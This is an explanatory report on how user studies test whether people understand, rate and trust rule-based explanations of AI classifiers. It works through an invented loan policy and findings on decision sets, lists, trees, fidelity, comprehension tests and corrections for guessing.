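# Testing whether people understand, like and trust rule-based explanations of AI systems

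## Rule-based explanations and what a user study measures

A rule-based explanation describes an AI system's output in if-then statements. Many AI systems sort cases into classes, such as loans to grant and loans to refuse. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to past data, and the model is often too large for anyone to read. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, have therefore built methods that describe a system's behaviour as a set of rules. To test whether the rules help people, researchers run user studies in which they show participants the rules and record what participants can do with them, how they rate them and whether they follow the system's advice.

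### One loan policy in four forms

A rule has a condition and a result. The condition is a statement about the case, or several statements joined by "and", and the result is the output for any case that fits. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Decision Rules* has this example: if a house is bigger than 100 square metres and has a garden, then its value is high. Both parts of the condition must hold, so the rule gives no result for a large house without a garden.

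Take an invented loan policy:

1. If income is under 30,000 and debts are over 10,000, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there are two or more missed payments, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Ana, another invented applicant, earns 28,000, owes 6,000 and has missed three payments. Her income fits line 1 but her debts do not, so line 1 does not apply. Line 2 does apply, so she is refused. Paying off her debts would not have helped, but she would have got the loan if she had missed one payment instead of three.

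In this form the policy is a decision list, so the order of the lines matters. The word "otherwise" stands for conditions that the line doesn't spell out. Line 3 looks like the simplest of the three, but in full it reads: approve if there are fewer than two missed payments and either income is at least 30,000 or debts are at most 10,000. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) objected to lists for this reason in *Interpretable Decision Sets*. In their example, the third line of a medical list assigns diabetes to patients above a certain age and body-mass index, but it applies only to patients who fit neither the lung-cancer line nor the depression line above it. When they measured the length of a rule in a list, they therefore added the lengths of all the rules before it.

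Their alternative was the decision set, a collection of if-then rules that a reader can take one at a time and in any order. The loan policy becomes:

- If income is under 30,000 and debts are over 10,000, refuse.
- If there are two or more missed payments, refuse.
- If there are fewer than two missed payments and income is 30,000 or more, approve.
- If there are fewer than two missed payments and debts are 10,000 or less, approve.

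Ana fits only the second rule. The decision set is longer than the list, and its rules can overlap. For example, someone with a low income, high debts and three missed payments fits both refusal rules, which does no harm because the result is the same. A decision set needs a tie-breaking procedure for cases where overlapping rules give different results, and a default result for cases where no rule fits. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, tie-breaking or the default decided between 14% and 22% of cases, so a reader who knew only the rules would not have known the result for a fair number of cases.

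A decision tree arranges the same logic as a series of branching tests. The first test is for missed payments, and two or more lead to refusal. The next test, for everyone else, is income, and 30,000 or more leads to approval. For those who remain, debts over 10,000 lead to refusal and smaller debts to approval. Ana's case ends at the first branch. A tree that starts with income gives the same decisions, but it needs the test for missed payments on two branches.

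The last form is the decision table, which lists combinations of conditions with the result of each:

| Missed payments | Income | Debts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| two or more | any | any | refuse |
| fewer than two | 30,000 or more | any | approve |
| fewer than two | under 30,000 | over 10,000 | refuse |
| fewer than two | under 30,000 | 10,000 or less | approve |

Every applicant fits exactly one row of the table, which makes gaps and contradictions easy to spot. With three yes-or-no conditions, a full table would have eight rows, but merging rows and ordering the conditions well reduces it to four. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, 2004) applied this method to rules extracted from neural networks. The table for one Benelux lender shrank from 192 combinations to 14, and the table for a public set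 of German credit data shrank from 6,600 to 11. For one applicant, a reader of the lender's table needed only four of the seven attributes to reach a decision, while a reader of the equivalent if-then rules would have had to find a failed condition in every rule before falling back on the default. Mues and colleagues expected tables to be faster to use and less prone to error, but they compared size, not people's answers.

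All four versions of the loan policy give the same output for every possible applicant, so if people do better with one of them, the difference must be due to the presentation. This makes the forms worth comparing in an experiment.

### The system, the imitation and the text

So far the rules have been the policy itself. In a decision set, as Lakkaraju and colleagues define it, the rules that people read also make the predictions. Often, though, the bank's decisions would come from something like a neural network, and the rules would come from a second, simpler model that imitates it, which researchers call a surrogate.

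Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, distinguish a black box *b*, whose workings are hidden or unreadable; an interpretable predictor *c*, which mimics *b*; and an explanation *e*, which they derive from *c*. To build *c*, one runs cases through *b*, records the outputs and fits a decision tree to them. The code for *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying such explanations, trains the tree on the network's predicted labels instead of the original ones. The rules therefore explain the predicted class and not the true one, as Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *CFIRE*. If the bank's network wrongly turns away people who would have repaid, a tree that mimics it well will turn them away too.

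The explanation a person sees is one step further from the AI system than the surrogate is. Ana's letter might read "refused because of three missed payments". That is one of four paths through a surrogate tree, which itself stands in for a network with thousands of numerical settings. The same surrogate could also appear as a table or a diagram. In *EUCA*, a design framework for explanations aimed at non-specialists, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) treat decision rules and decision trees as two of twelve "explanatory forms" and separately list the algorithms that can produce each form. They tried out the forms on cards with 32 laypeople, without needing a finished system.

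A participant who answers wrongly in a user study may thus have misread the explanation, or read it correctly while the surrogate misdescribed the system. To handle this, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, distinguished the AI's prediction, the surrogate's prediction and the participant's estimate, and chose test cases on which the first two agreed 90% of the time. They scored participants against the AI's predictions, so someone who applied the displayed rules perfectly would have got about 90%, and a score of 80% is only about 10 points below that.

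### Fidelity and coverage

That 90% is a fidelity figure. Fidelity is how often the explanation gives the same output as the AI system it explains:

fidelity = cases with the same output from both ÷ all cases compared

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 old applications through both its network and the loan rules, and the outputs match for 920. Fidelity is then 92%, regardless of whether the applicants repaid their loans. Repayment would matter for measuring accuracy.

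Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule applies. If 150 of the 1,000 applicants have incomes under 30,000 and debts over 10,000, the first refusal rule has a coverage of 15%. If the network refuses 141 of those 150, the rule matches the network's decision in 94% of the cases it covers, a figure that several methods call precision. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on "anchors" (rules that explain one prediction), defines precision for a case *x*, a system *f* and a rule *c* as the probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for cases *z* that meet *c*. Adding conditions to a rule can raise its precision but tends to lower its coverage, because each condition excludes cases. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the usual compromise, which is to set a minimum precision and then look for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach it.

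Higher fidelity does not always require more rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from a network that classifies linked items. On Cora, a standard collection of research papers joined by citations, the new method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an older one reached 78.6% with 318. But 77 rules are still a lot to read. The medical decision set from Lakkaraju and colleagues had 12, and the trees in Rawshan and colleagues' experiment were two or three tests deep. Findings from user studies of about a dozen rules may not apply to the larger sets that high fidelity sometimes requires.

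One way around the problem is to explain a single decision (a local explanation) rather than the whole system (a global explanation). Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old with no job who asks for a loan of 10,000. The explanation includes the rule that led to the denial, which is that applicants aged 25 or under with no job are denied loans over 5,000. It also includes rules that would have led to a loan, for example being over 25 and asking for 5,000 or less. To find these rules, their method generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, half with the same decision and half with the opposite. It then fits a small decision tree to these applicants and reads the rules from the relevant paths.

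On the German credit data, these local trees gave the same output as the black box for the applicant being explained 92.5% of the time, against 88.0% for one global tree. The gap in fidelity was far larger, 0.988 against 0.571 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each tree's fidelity was measured on the cases used to build it, and a small neighbourhood is easier to fit. A local tree is not guaranteed to match the black box outside its neighbourhood. A local rule about Ana may be wrong for an applicant with three times her income, so a study that shows participants Ana's rule and then asks them about that applicant is testing how well they guess.

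### Three levels of evaluation

Fidelity, coverage and the number of rules can be measured without participants. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) addresses how much such measures can show, and proposes sorting evaluations into three levels.

At the most demanding level of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, real users do their real task. Loan officers, for example, would work through actual files with the explanations on screen, and researchers would count the errors or unfair refusals the officers caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a proper baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test the system on the task it was built for.

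Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing a simplified task. Laypeople might read the loan policy and predict the output for made-up applicants, say what change would reverse a decision, or pick the better of two explanations. They cost less and are easier to recruit than loan officers, and the researchers can control time pressure or the complexity of the rules. This level suits general questions about explanations, but it doesn't show whether a form that works for laypeople with made-up applicants also works for a loan officer with a heavy caseload.

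In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compare methods on a measurable stand-in for ease of understanding, such as the number of rules, without involving people. Müller and colleagues tested their rule-extraction method this way on 700 models across 14 datasets, a scale that would be impractical for a user study. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in reflects understanding, or while a method is still immature. They wanted the levels of evaluation to inform one another, with findings from real tasks used to design the simplified tasks, and findings from both used to choose the stand-ins.

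In practice, the bottom level is the most common. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with explainability keywords. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a human study of some kind. A search by terms will miss studies that use other words, so the true share is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

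### What the studies measure

User studies of whether an explanation "works" measure several things, and this report uses a separate term for each. Understanding is what a person can correctly work out about the system's behaviour, as shown by a comprehension test with right and wrong answers. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the system. Explanation satisfaction is how good, useful or easy they say the explanation is. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice, whatever the person says about trusting it. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) summarises a framework by the psychologists Hoffman, Mueller and Klein that also has separate measures for understanding, satisfaction,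 trust and reliance, and for how well the person and system perform together.

Separating these measures matters because they can give different results. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw loan and fraud models as a formula and as three kinds of simplified rule. Between 92% and 100% of their answers about the effect of a given condition were correct, whichever form they saw, yet they found all three kinds of rule easier than the formula. When asked which they would use, people in finance and risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose point-based rules in 72%. Because nearly all answers were correct, the comprehension test had little room to show a difference between the forms, and a harder test might have shown one.

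*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) studied explanations for software that predicts how business processes will turn out. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the output, improved people's performance on the task, but rule-based explanations were rated higher for satisfaction and simplicity. Rule-based explanations produced no significant change in how often people agreed with the system or how confident they felt. Averages can also hide disagreement among participants. In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), twelve participants commented that rule-based explanations were useful and easy to understand, while twelve found them hard to understand and pointed to the lack of any reasoning behind the rules.

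### Conditions and groups

Any of these measures means little without a baseline. Suppose participants predict 80% of the bank's decisions correctly after reading the rules. If the bank approves 80% of applicants, they could have got the same score by answering "approve" every time. Rawshan and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their test cases so that each of the two outputs was correct half the time and blind guessing would score 50%.

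The more general remedy is an experiment with conditions. An experimental condition, unlike the condition of a rule, is one version of what participants see, such as the loan policy as a list or the same policy as a table. A control group does the same task without the thing being tested. Its participants might see the bank's decisions but no explanation, which shows how well people do the task from the applicants' details alone.

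In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 47 students from a data-mining course and asked each about either a decision set or a decision list, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one form to the other. However, the groups may differ by chance, for example if one has more quick readers. Assigning people at random and recruiting enough of them reduces this risk.

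In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through all the conditions and serves as their own comparison, so differences in ability matter less and the study needs fewer people. However, practice in earlier conditions can improve participants' performance in later ones. Rawshan and colleagues ran a preliminary study of this type with 24 students, who used both decision trees and "weights" (numbers for how strongly each attribute pushes the output one way or the other), in random order.

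Their main experiment, with 340 participants, mixed the two designs. The type of explanation and its complexity varied between participants, but each participant predicted the AI's output in some trials with the explanation on screen and in others without it. In a mushroom classification task, people in the rules group were right 78.7% of the time with the tree in view and 63.9% of the time without it. The second figure measures how well people did from memory, after studying the tree in other trials and getting feedback on the AI's actual output along the way. Measuring how people do without ever seeing the rules would require a separate control group.

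## Comprehension tests for rules

A comprehension test consists of questions about a system's behaviour that have right and wrong answers. To write one, researchers have to choose the task, whether people may look at the rules while they answer, and what counts as a right answer. These choices can change which kind of explanation leads to the best scores.

### Five tasks on one loan policy

The invented loan policy is short enough to illustrate every task. The bank refuses anyone with two or more missed payments. It also refuses anyone with an income under 30,000 and debts over 10,000. It approves everyone else.

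In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a given case. A question might read, *Cara earns 42,000, owes 18,000 and has missed one payment. Will the bank approve her loan?* Under the bank's rules it will, because large debts lead to refusal only when income is under 30,000. Someone who remembers only that large debts are bad will get this wrong. Cara is therefore a more useful case than an applicant with a high income and no debts, because most people would expect a bank to approve that applicant even if they hadn't read any rules.

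Participants must not see the system's output beforehand, or they could copy it. Rawshan and colleagues also hid the surrogate's prediction in these trials and removed the black outline that had marked the path through the decision tree in the tutorial.

Predicting what a system will do is different from agreeing with it. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, showed 122 people explanations of recommendations and varied only the order of the six sentences. When the order followed the way a person had interpreted earlier texts, people answered 86.5% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 63.9% to 73.0% for three other orderings. The order had no reliable overall effect on whether people accepted the recommendation, so a study that recorded only acceptance would have missed the difference in comprehension.

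In a verification task, the researcher gives an output and asks whether it is correct. *A clerk has refused Dev, who earns 26,000, owes 9,000 and has missed one payment. Does this decision follow the rules?* It does not, because Dev's debts are under 10,000. A variant leaves out some of the facts. *Eva has missed four payments. Can you be sure that the bank will refuse her?* The answer is yes, because four missed payments lead to refusal whatever her income and debts. If the question gave only her income, 22,000, the answer would be no. Unlike questions that give all the facts, this variant directly tests whether people know which facts are enough to determine the decision.

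In the counterfactual task, people judge whether a change to a case would change the decision. *Ben earns 24,000, owes 15,000 and has missed three payments, and the bank has refused him. Would it have approved him if he had owed only 8,000?* The answer is no. With smaller debts, Ben would no longer fit the rule about income and debts, but he would still be refused for his three missed payments. People who check only the rule about income and debts will answer yes.

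Researchers can also ask people to find a change themselves, but the question *Which single change would have got Ben the loan?* has no answer, because Ben needs fewer missed payments and either a higher income or smaller debts. Ana, who earns 28,000, owes 6,000 and has also missed three payments, needs only fewer missed payments. If every case in a test were like Ana's, the test could not show whether people check for a second rule.

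The form of the explanation affects how hard Ben's case is. In the decision set, he fits both refusal rules, and a reader who goes through all the rules will find both. In the decision tree that begins with missed payments, his path ends at the first branch, and debts do not appear on it. The reader of the tree has to change the case and trace it again from the top, so the counterfactual task includes a forward simulation.

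Another task is to name the decisive factor. *Which of the facts about Ana led the bank to refuse her?* The answer is her missed payments. Rawshan and colleagues call this task "attribution simulation", though they did not use it. The task works badly when rules overlap. If "decisive" means sufficient for refusal, Ben's case has two decisive factors: his missed payments, and his low income together with his debts. If it means that changing that fact alone would have reversed the decision, his case has none. Researchers need to define "decisive" for participants or leave such cases out.

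Finally, researchers can ask people to describe the system's logic in their own words: *How does the bank decide whom to refuse?* A full answer would give both refusal rules with all their conditions. The answer "They refuse people who miss payments or have big debts" leaves out income, so the scorer has to decide whether to give it half a mark. Open questions take more work to score, but people are much less likely to get them right by guessing.

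### An early comparison of sets and lists

A 2016 user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues used two of these tasks. The 47 students saw either a decision set or a decision list for diagnosing patients. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions and wrote two descriptions.

The true-or-false questions gave part of a patient's record, as in Eva's case. In one, students had to decide whether they could be "absolutely sure" that a smoker with a respiratory illness had lung cancer. They could not, because the rule also required the patient to be 50 or older. Students with the decision set got 97% of these questions right and took 28 seconds on average, while those with the list got 82% right and took 36 seconds.

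The gap between the decision set and the decision list was much larger when students wrote descriptions. They had to describe all the characteristics of patients with a given disease, and two evaluators marked each answer right or wrong. The evaluators agreed on 89% of the answers, and Lakkaraju and colleagues discarded the rest. Among the remaining answers, 81% of those written with the decision set were right, compared with 17% of those written with the list. Some students in both groups described only one rule when several led to the same disease. Students using the list also forgot that a line applies only when the lines above it do not, or described one disease by the absence of another.

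A reader may need only one or two lines of a list to answer a true-or-false question. To describe a disease that appears low in the list, the reader has to work out what all the earlier lines exclude. Correct descriptions averaged 121 words and took more than six minutes with the list, compared with 31 words and under two minutes with the set. If the groups were of similar size, though, the averages for the list come from fewer than ten answers.

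Separate algorithms had produced the set and the list from the same patient records, so the two groups read policies that differed in content as well as form. The list had no rule for two rare cancers. These differences may explain some of the gap. The phrase "absolutely sure" is also a problem, because a patient who fits a lung-cancer rule may also fit a depression rule, and the tie-breaking procedure then determines which one applies. A reader can safely answer "yes" only by taking each rule by itself.

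### What a guess is worth

Someone who has not read the rules will still answer about half of true-or-false questions correctly. This average score from blind guessing is called the chance level, and it is 1 ÷ *n* for a question with *n* equally attractive options.

There is a standard correction for guessing. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance *g* of being right each time. The expected score *p* is then:

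p = k + (1 − k) × g

Solving for *k* gives the corrected score:

k = (p − g) ÷ (1 − g)

For the true-or-false questions in the study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, *g* is 0.5, so 97% becomes 94% and 82% becomes 64%, and the gap grows from 15 points to 30. The correction doubles any gap on a two-option test, but it also doubles the margin of error, so it does not make the evidence stronger. It is useful for showing how far a score is from what someone who knew nothing would be expected to get by guessing.

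The correction is based on the assumption that people either know an answer or guess blindly, but people often have partial knowledge or are confidently wrong. A person who has forgotten the exact limit on missed payments, but remembers that they count against an applicant, will do better than by guessing. Someone who believes that large debts always lead to refusal will be wrong about every applicant like Cara, rather than the half expected from guessing. With enough misunderstandings of this kind, a corrected score can fall below zero.

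Luck also affects one person's score more than a group's average. On 20 questions with two options, a person who guesses every time has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. In a group of 50 guessers, about one would do so on average.

### Allowing "I don't know"

Researchers can let people answer "I don't know" instead of correcting for guesses afterwards. This suits rules that explain a single decision. For example, the rule explaining Ana's refusal covers people with two or more missed payments. Cara has missed only one, so a participant who has seen only that rule should answer "I don't know" about her.

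Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, used this approach with 26 students who were taking or had taken a machine-learning course. They compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which explains a prediction by giving a weight to each of the most important attributes. One system predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another whether a released prisoner would be re-arrested. Students first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then two. At each stage they predicted the system's output for ten new cases, with instructions to answer only if they were very confident.

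Ribeiro and colleagues scored the students' answers in two ways. Precision was the share of right answers among the questions that a student answered, and coverage was the share of questions that the student answered at all. (For a rule, the same words describe how often it matches the system and how many cases it applies to.)

| What students had seen | Income: precision | Income: coverage | Re-arrest: precision | Re-arrest: coverage |
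|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

After one explanation on the income data, students shown an anchor made no mistakes but answered fewer than half of the questions. Students shown a LIME explanation answered nearly all of them, but almost a third of those answers were wrong. Which group did better depends on the scoring. The LIME group got about 61% of all the questions right and the anchor group 43%. If students had tossed a coin instead of saying "I don't know", the LIME group would have scored about 66% and the anchor group about 72%.

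Ribeiro and colleagues put precision first. They argue that people who are confident about what a model will do, but often wrong, hardly understand it. That is a good argument where a wrong prediction has serious consequences. But students in the anchor group could answer only a quarter of the questions about re-arrest, so they did not know much about the system either. The LIME group answered more than twice as many of those questions with the same precision.

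The results after two explanations are also mixed. LIME was slightly ahead on both measures for income, but its precision fell sharply for re-arrest. Each student used one method per dataset, so each figure comes from only about 13 people, and swings of this size are not surprising. Anchors had their clearest advantage in speed. On the income data, students needed 13 seconds per prediction after one anchor and 28.5 after one LIME explanation. In a further task, students predicted a system's answers to questions about two pictures. Their precision was 93.0% and 98.9% with anchors, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME, though coverage was again lower with anchors.

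### Reading rules and remembering them

A test that keeps the rules in view measures how well people can read and apply them, whereas a test that hides the rules also depends on memory. Memory matters less for a loan officer who has the rules on screen all day than for a customer who reads them once and tries to recall them a month later.

Rawshan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment here to separate the two. Its 340 participants had passed a screening that excluded another 300. Each did forty forward trials and then forty counterfactual trials, with the explanation in view for half of each. The systems were small neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using at most six attributes. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, the experiment labelled the two outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2".

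One group saw rules as a decision tree. Another saw a weight for each attribute. Participants in this group multiplied each attribute's value by its weight and added up the results, and a positive total meant Type 2. A third group saw a random mixture of the two. The depth of the tree and the number of weights made no significant difference.

On wine, people in the rules group predicted the network's output correctly 74.8% of the time with the tree in view and 63.9% without it, a smaller drop than on mushrooms (78.7% to 63.9%). Seeing the explanation made little difference to accuracy in the weights group or the mixed group. As a result, neither form was better overall. Rules beat weights on mushrooms when people could see the explanation (78.7% to 65.6%), but weights beat rules on wine when they could not (72.3% to 63.9%). Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushrooms because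 the tree was slightly smaller and because the attributes had a less linear relationship to the output, which a weighted sum captures poorly.

Corrected for guessing, with a chance level of 50%, the mushroom scores are about 57% with the tree in view and 28% from memory. If people either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew about twice as many answers when they could see the tree.

The corrected scores are probably too low, since even a person who followed the tree perfectly would have scored only 90%. If "knowing" means following the tree, the formula becomes (p − 0.5) ÷ 0.4, and the results rise to about 72% and 35%. The figure from memory does not measure recall alone, because people received feedback after each forward trial.

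### How people worked out their answers

In the preliminary study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud and identified seven strategies from what they said. When they could see the tree, students started at the top, compared the attribute with the threshold, took the branch and repeated the process. Without the tree, they tried to do the same from memory, and they could take the wrong branch if they forgot one item. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72, and another could not recall which attribute came next.

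Some students who used weights predicted by rough arithmetic, ignoring the attributes that contributed little to the total. Others remembered only the direction of each effect, for example that a high alcohol content pointed to Type 2. This takes far less memory than a tree with exact thresholds, which may be why the weights group did only slightly worse when the explanation was removed.

For the counterfactual task, students had to choose one attribute and move its slider just far enough to reverse the network's output. Students given weights either calculated the change they needed, which was practical only when they could see the weights, or estimated it from their sense of which attributes mattered most. Students given a tree moved an attribute across a threshold, usually the one at the top of the tree or the one just above the final result. Students in both groups sometimes repeated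 a change from an earlier trial, which saved effort but ignored the new case.

The loan policy shows how these shortcuts can fail. Suppose a participant has just reversed Ana's refusal by reducing her missed payments to one. The same change moves Ben's case to a different branch of the tree, which also ends in refusal.

### Scoring against the system or against the rules

In the main experiment, people found the counterfactual task harder. On wine, they reversed the network's output in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly. Participants had to choose an attribute and a new value for it, not one of two answers, so the 26.8% cannot be compared with a chance level of 50%. Measuring the actual chance level would require making random changes and counting how many reversed the output.

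Poor results on the wine rules don't necessarily mean that people misunderstood them, because Rawshan and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it changed the neural network's output. Suppose the bank's decisions come from a network that the loan rules merely imitate, and the network starts approving people at an income of 33,000, not the 30,000 given in the rules. Participants are asked what income would be enough for an applicant who earns 28,000, owes 12,000 and has no missed payments. An answer of 30,500 follows the rules correctly but would be marked wrong, because the network would still reject the applicant.

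The researchers could limit this problem in forward trials by choosing which cases to show, but not in counterfactual trials, where each participant created a new case by moving the slider. The instruction to make the smallest possible change worsened the problem because it led people with a tree to stop just past a threshold, where even a slight error in the tree's threshold leaves the network's output unchanged. The rules group did make smaller changes than the others.

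Simulations suggest that this could account for much of the low score. Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of users to the participants' answers and scored its choices against both the explanation and the network. On the wine data, with the tree in view, moving an attribute across a threshold reversed the tree's output 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2%. The two main strategies for weights reversed the weights' output 57.0% and 55.8% of the time, and the network's 47.3% and 50.3%. So the strategy for rules did slightly better than those for weights when scored against the explanation, but much worse against the network. The same analysis of the participants' own answers would be more convincing than this one of simulated users.

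To test whether people can read a form of explanation, researchers should score answers against the rules. To test whether the explanation helps people deal with the actual system, they should score answers against the system's decisions, since an applicant who follows a misleading rule still doesn't get the loan. Reporting both scores would separate errors in reading the explanation from errors in the explanation itself.

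### Right predictions, wrong reasons

A person may also predict a system well without being able to describe how it works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in 200 people. The explanations were heatmaps on line charts, not rules, but the tasks were the same as those for rules. A supposed AI system sorted the charts into two classes by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley, and the heatmap highlighted that stretch. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and 20 without, and then described the pattern they thought the system used.

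In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the average score on the final 20 predictions was 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Some people scored high while others stayed near chance. A corrected score also doesn't show whether people split this way. The 57% for mushrooms could mean that everyone knew the answer in 57% of trials, or that 57% of people knew it every time.

Of the 51 people in this group, 14 named the right pattern, 31 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line, and 6 named none. Some people who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern. They may have picked up a cue that usually gave the right answer, or recognised the pattern but lacked the words for it. On a prediction test alone, they would all have appeared to understand the system.

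To mark the descriptions, two coders sorted all 200 independently and agreed on 86.5%. Some agreement happens by chance, so Baer and colleagues also reported Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as the correction for guessing:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.745, which implies that the coders would have agreed on about 47% of the answers if they had assigned the categories at random in the same proportions. They settled the remaining 27 cases by discussion. Lakkaraju and colleagues had instead dropped the answers on which their evaluators disagreed, which risks removing the vaguer ones.

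The coders also had to choose whether to score answers against the system or against the explanation. Other groups in the study saw heatmaps that partly highlighted the wrong stretch. If a participant accurately described that stretch, the coders still marked the answer as incorrect, because the stretch did not separate the classes.

### Checking the test itself

A test with clear right answers may still mostly measure arithmetic, or patience with long questions, rather than comprehension of the rules. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) checked carefully whether their test measured comprehension. Their rules concerned fairness in decisions such as hiring and were not if-then explanations of an AI system, but the same checks would work for a test on loan rules.

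In the first of two surveys, the hiring version of the rule required that women and men each make up the same share of job offers as of applicants. Participants then answered nine questions. One asked how many women must receive offers if 100 men and 200 women apply and ten men receive offers (the answer is 20). Another asked whether the rule always lets a manager choose only the most qualified people (it does not). Three were verification tasks, in which people judged whether a pictured outcome obeyed the rule.

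Before the survey, nine people worked through a draft and discussed each question with Saha and colleagues. Some answered from their own idea of fairness instead of the rule. The researchers then rewrote parts of the survey and added a question about whether people had used the rule they were given.

They then checked whether the nine questions belonged together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For a test with *k* questions it is:

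alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions ÷ variance of the total score)

Alpha approaches 1 when people who get one question right also tend to get the others right, because total scores then spread out. It is close to 0 when the answers are unrelated. In the first survey, with 147 people, alpha was 0.71, which met the usual standard, and eight of the nine questions correlated well enough with the total score.

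Consistent questions may still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers compared the scores with other evidence. They asked people to explain the rule in their own words, this time with the rule hidden. People who explained it correctly had scored 7.7 out of 9 on average, and those who explained it wrongly had scored 4.2. Two of the nine questions had four options and seven had two, so blind guessing would give an average of 4.0. The people who could not explain the rule had therefore scored about as well as guessers, as one would hope with a valid test. Scores were also higher among people who said they had applied only the rule (7.1) than among those who said they had used their own ideas (4.9).

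The test was less reliable in the second survey, which had 349 people and four fairness rules. Alpha was only 0.38 for the whole sample, 0.64 for the rule most like the original one, and 0.39 for a rule about qualified applicants who do not get offers. Saha and colleagues removed weak questions separately for each rule, leaving four to eight per rule, and converted the scores to percentages. People who explained the rule correctly still tended to score higher, but confidence in applying the rule was no longer related to scores. People who disliked the rule scored slightly higher than those who liked it.

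A set of questions chosen because it works well in one sample will usually work less well in the next, so the shortened tests need to be checked on a new group of participants. Guessing would also give different average scores on these tests, about 38% on the four questions left for the rule about rejected applicants and about 43% on the seven left for the simplest rule. After allowing for education, people scored 11 points lower on the rule about rejected applicants than on the simplest rule, but up to five of those points could be due to the mix of questions. The average score across all four rules was 53%, not far above guessing.

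The surveys had the same problem as the interviews. Although the instructions told people to use only the rule, 57 of 146 people in the first survey and 174 of 348 in the second said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas. These people were worse at explaining the rule, but no more likely to dislike it. Saha and colleagues concluded that people used their own ideas because they had not understood the rule. A test on loan rules could have the same problem, because participants may answer according to whom they think a bank should refuse. Neutral labels such as "Type 1" make this less likely, but they also remove the familiar setting of a loan decision.

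## How length, new terms and layout change the results

People's scores on a comprehension test depend on the rules they see as well as the questions they answer. To explain a bank's network, a researcher could show four rules or forty, name a recurring pair of conditions, or print the rules in columns instead of sentences. The researcher is free to choose among these options, and the choice can affect how quickly people answer, how often they are right and how convincing they find the explanation.

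### What to hold equal

Shortening an explanation can lower its fidelity, and a simple comparison with the full version then cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of fidelity. Suppose a researcher reduces the loan policy to refusing anyone with two or more missed payments and approving everyone else. People will apply this short version quickly and with few mistakes. But the bank also refuses people with low incomes and large debts. If it turns away 100 of every 1,000 applicants for that reason alone, someone who applies the short version perfectly will wrongly predict that all 100 are approved. Rawshan and colleagues limited this problem in their forward trials through their choice of cases.

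The amount of information is harder to equalise. One explanation might be "The bank refused Ana because she missed three payments", and another "The bank would have approved Ana if she had missed one payment instead of three". Both are about missed payments, but only the second gives a number that the bank would have accepted. If people do better with the second explanation, the reason may be the extra fact rather than the "what if" form.

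Visual quality also affects the results. A coloured tree diagram may beat a list in small grey type only because someone designed it more carefully. In pilot studies for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that response time and accuracy both changed with the position of the boxes on the screen, the colour of the text, the use of rules or narrative paragraphs, and whether the condition came before or after the result. They chose the arrangement that worked best, with conditions in blue and results in orange, and used it throughout their experiments.

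Researchers can most easily hold everything else equal when they write the rules themselves. Lage and colleagues did this, imitating the decision sets that algorithms produce. This made their study less realistic, since the rules did not come from an AI system and fidelity was not a factor.

### Decision sets about aliens

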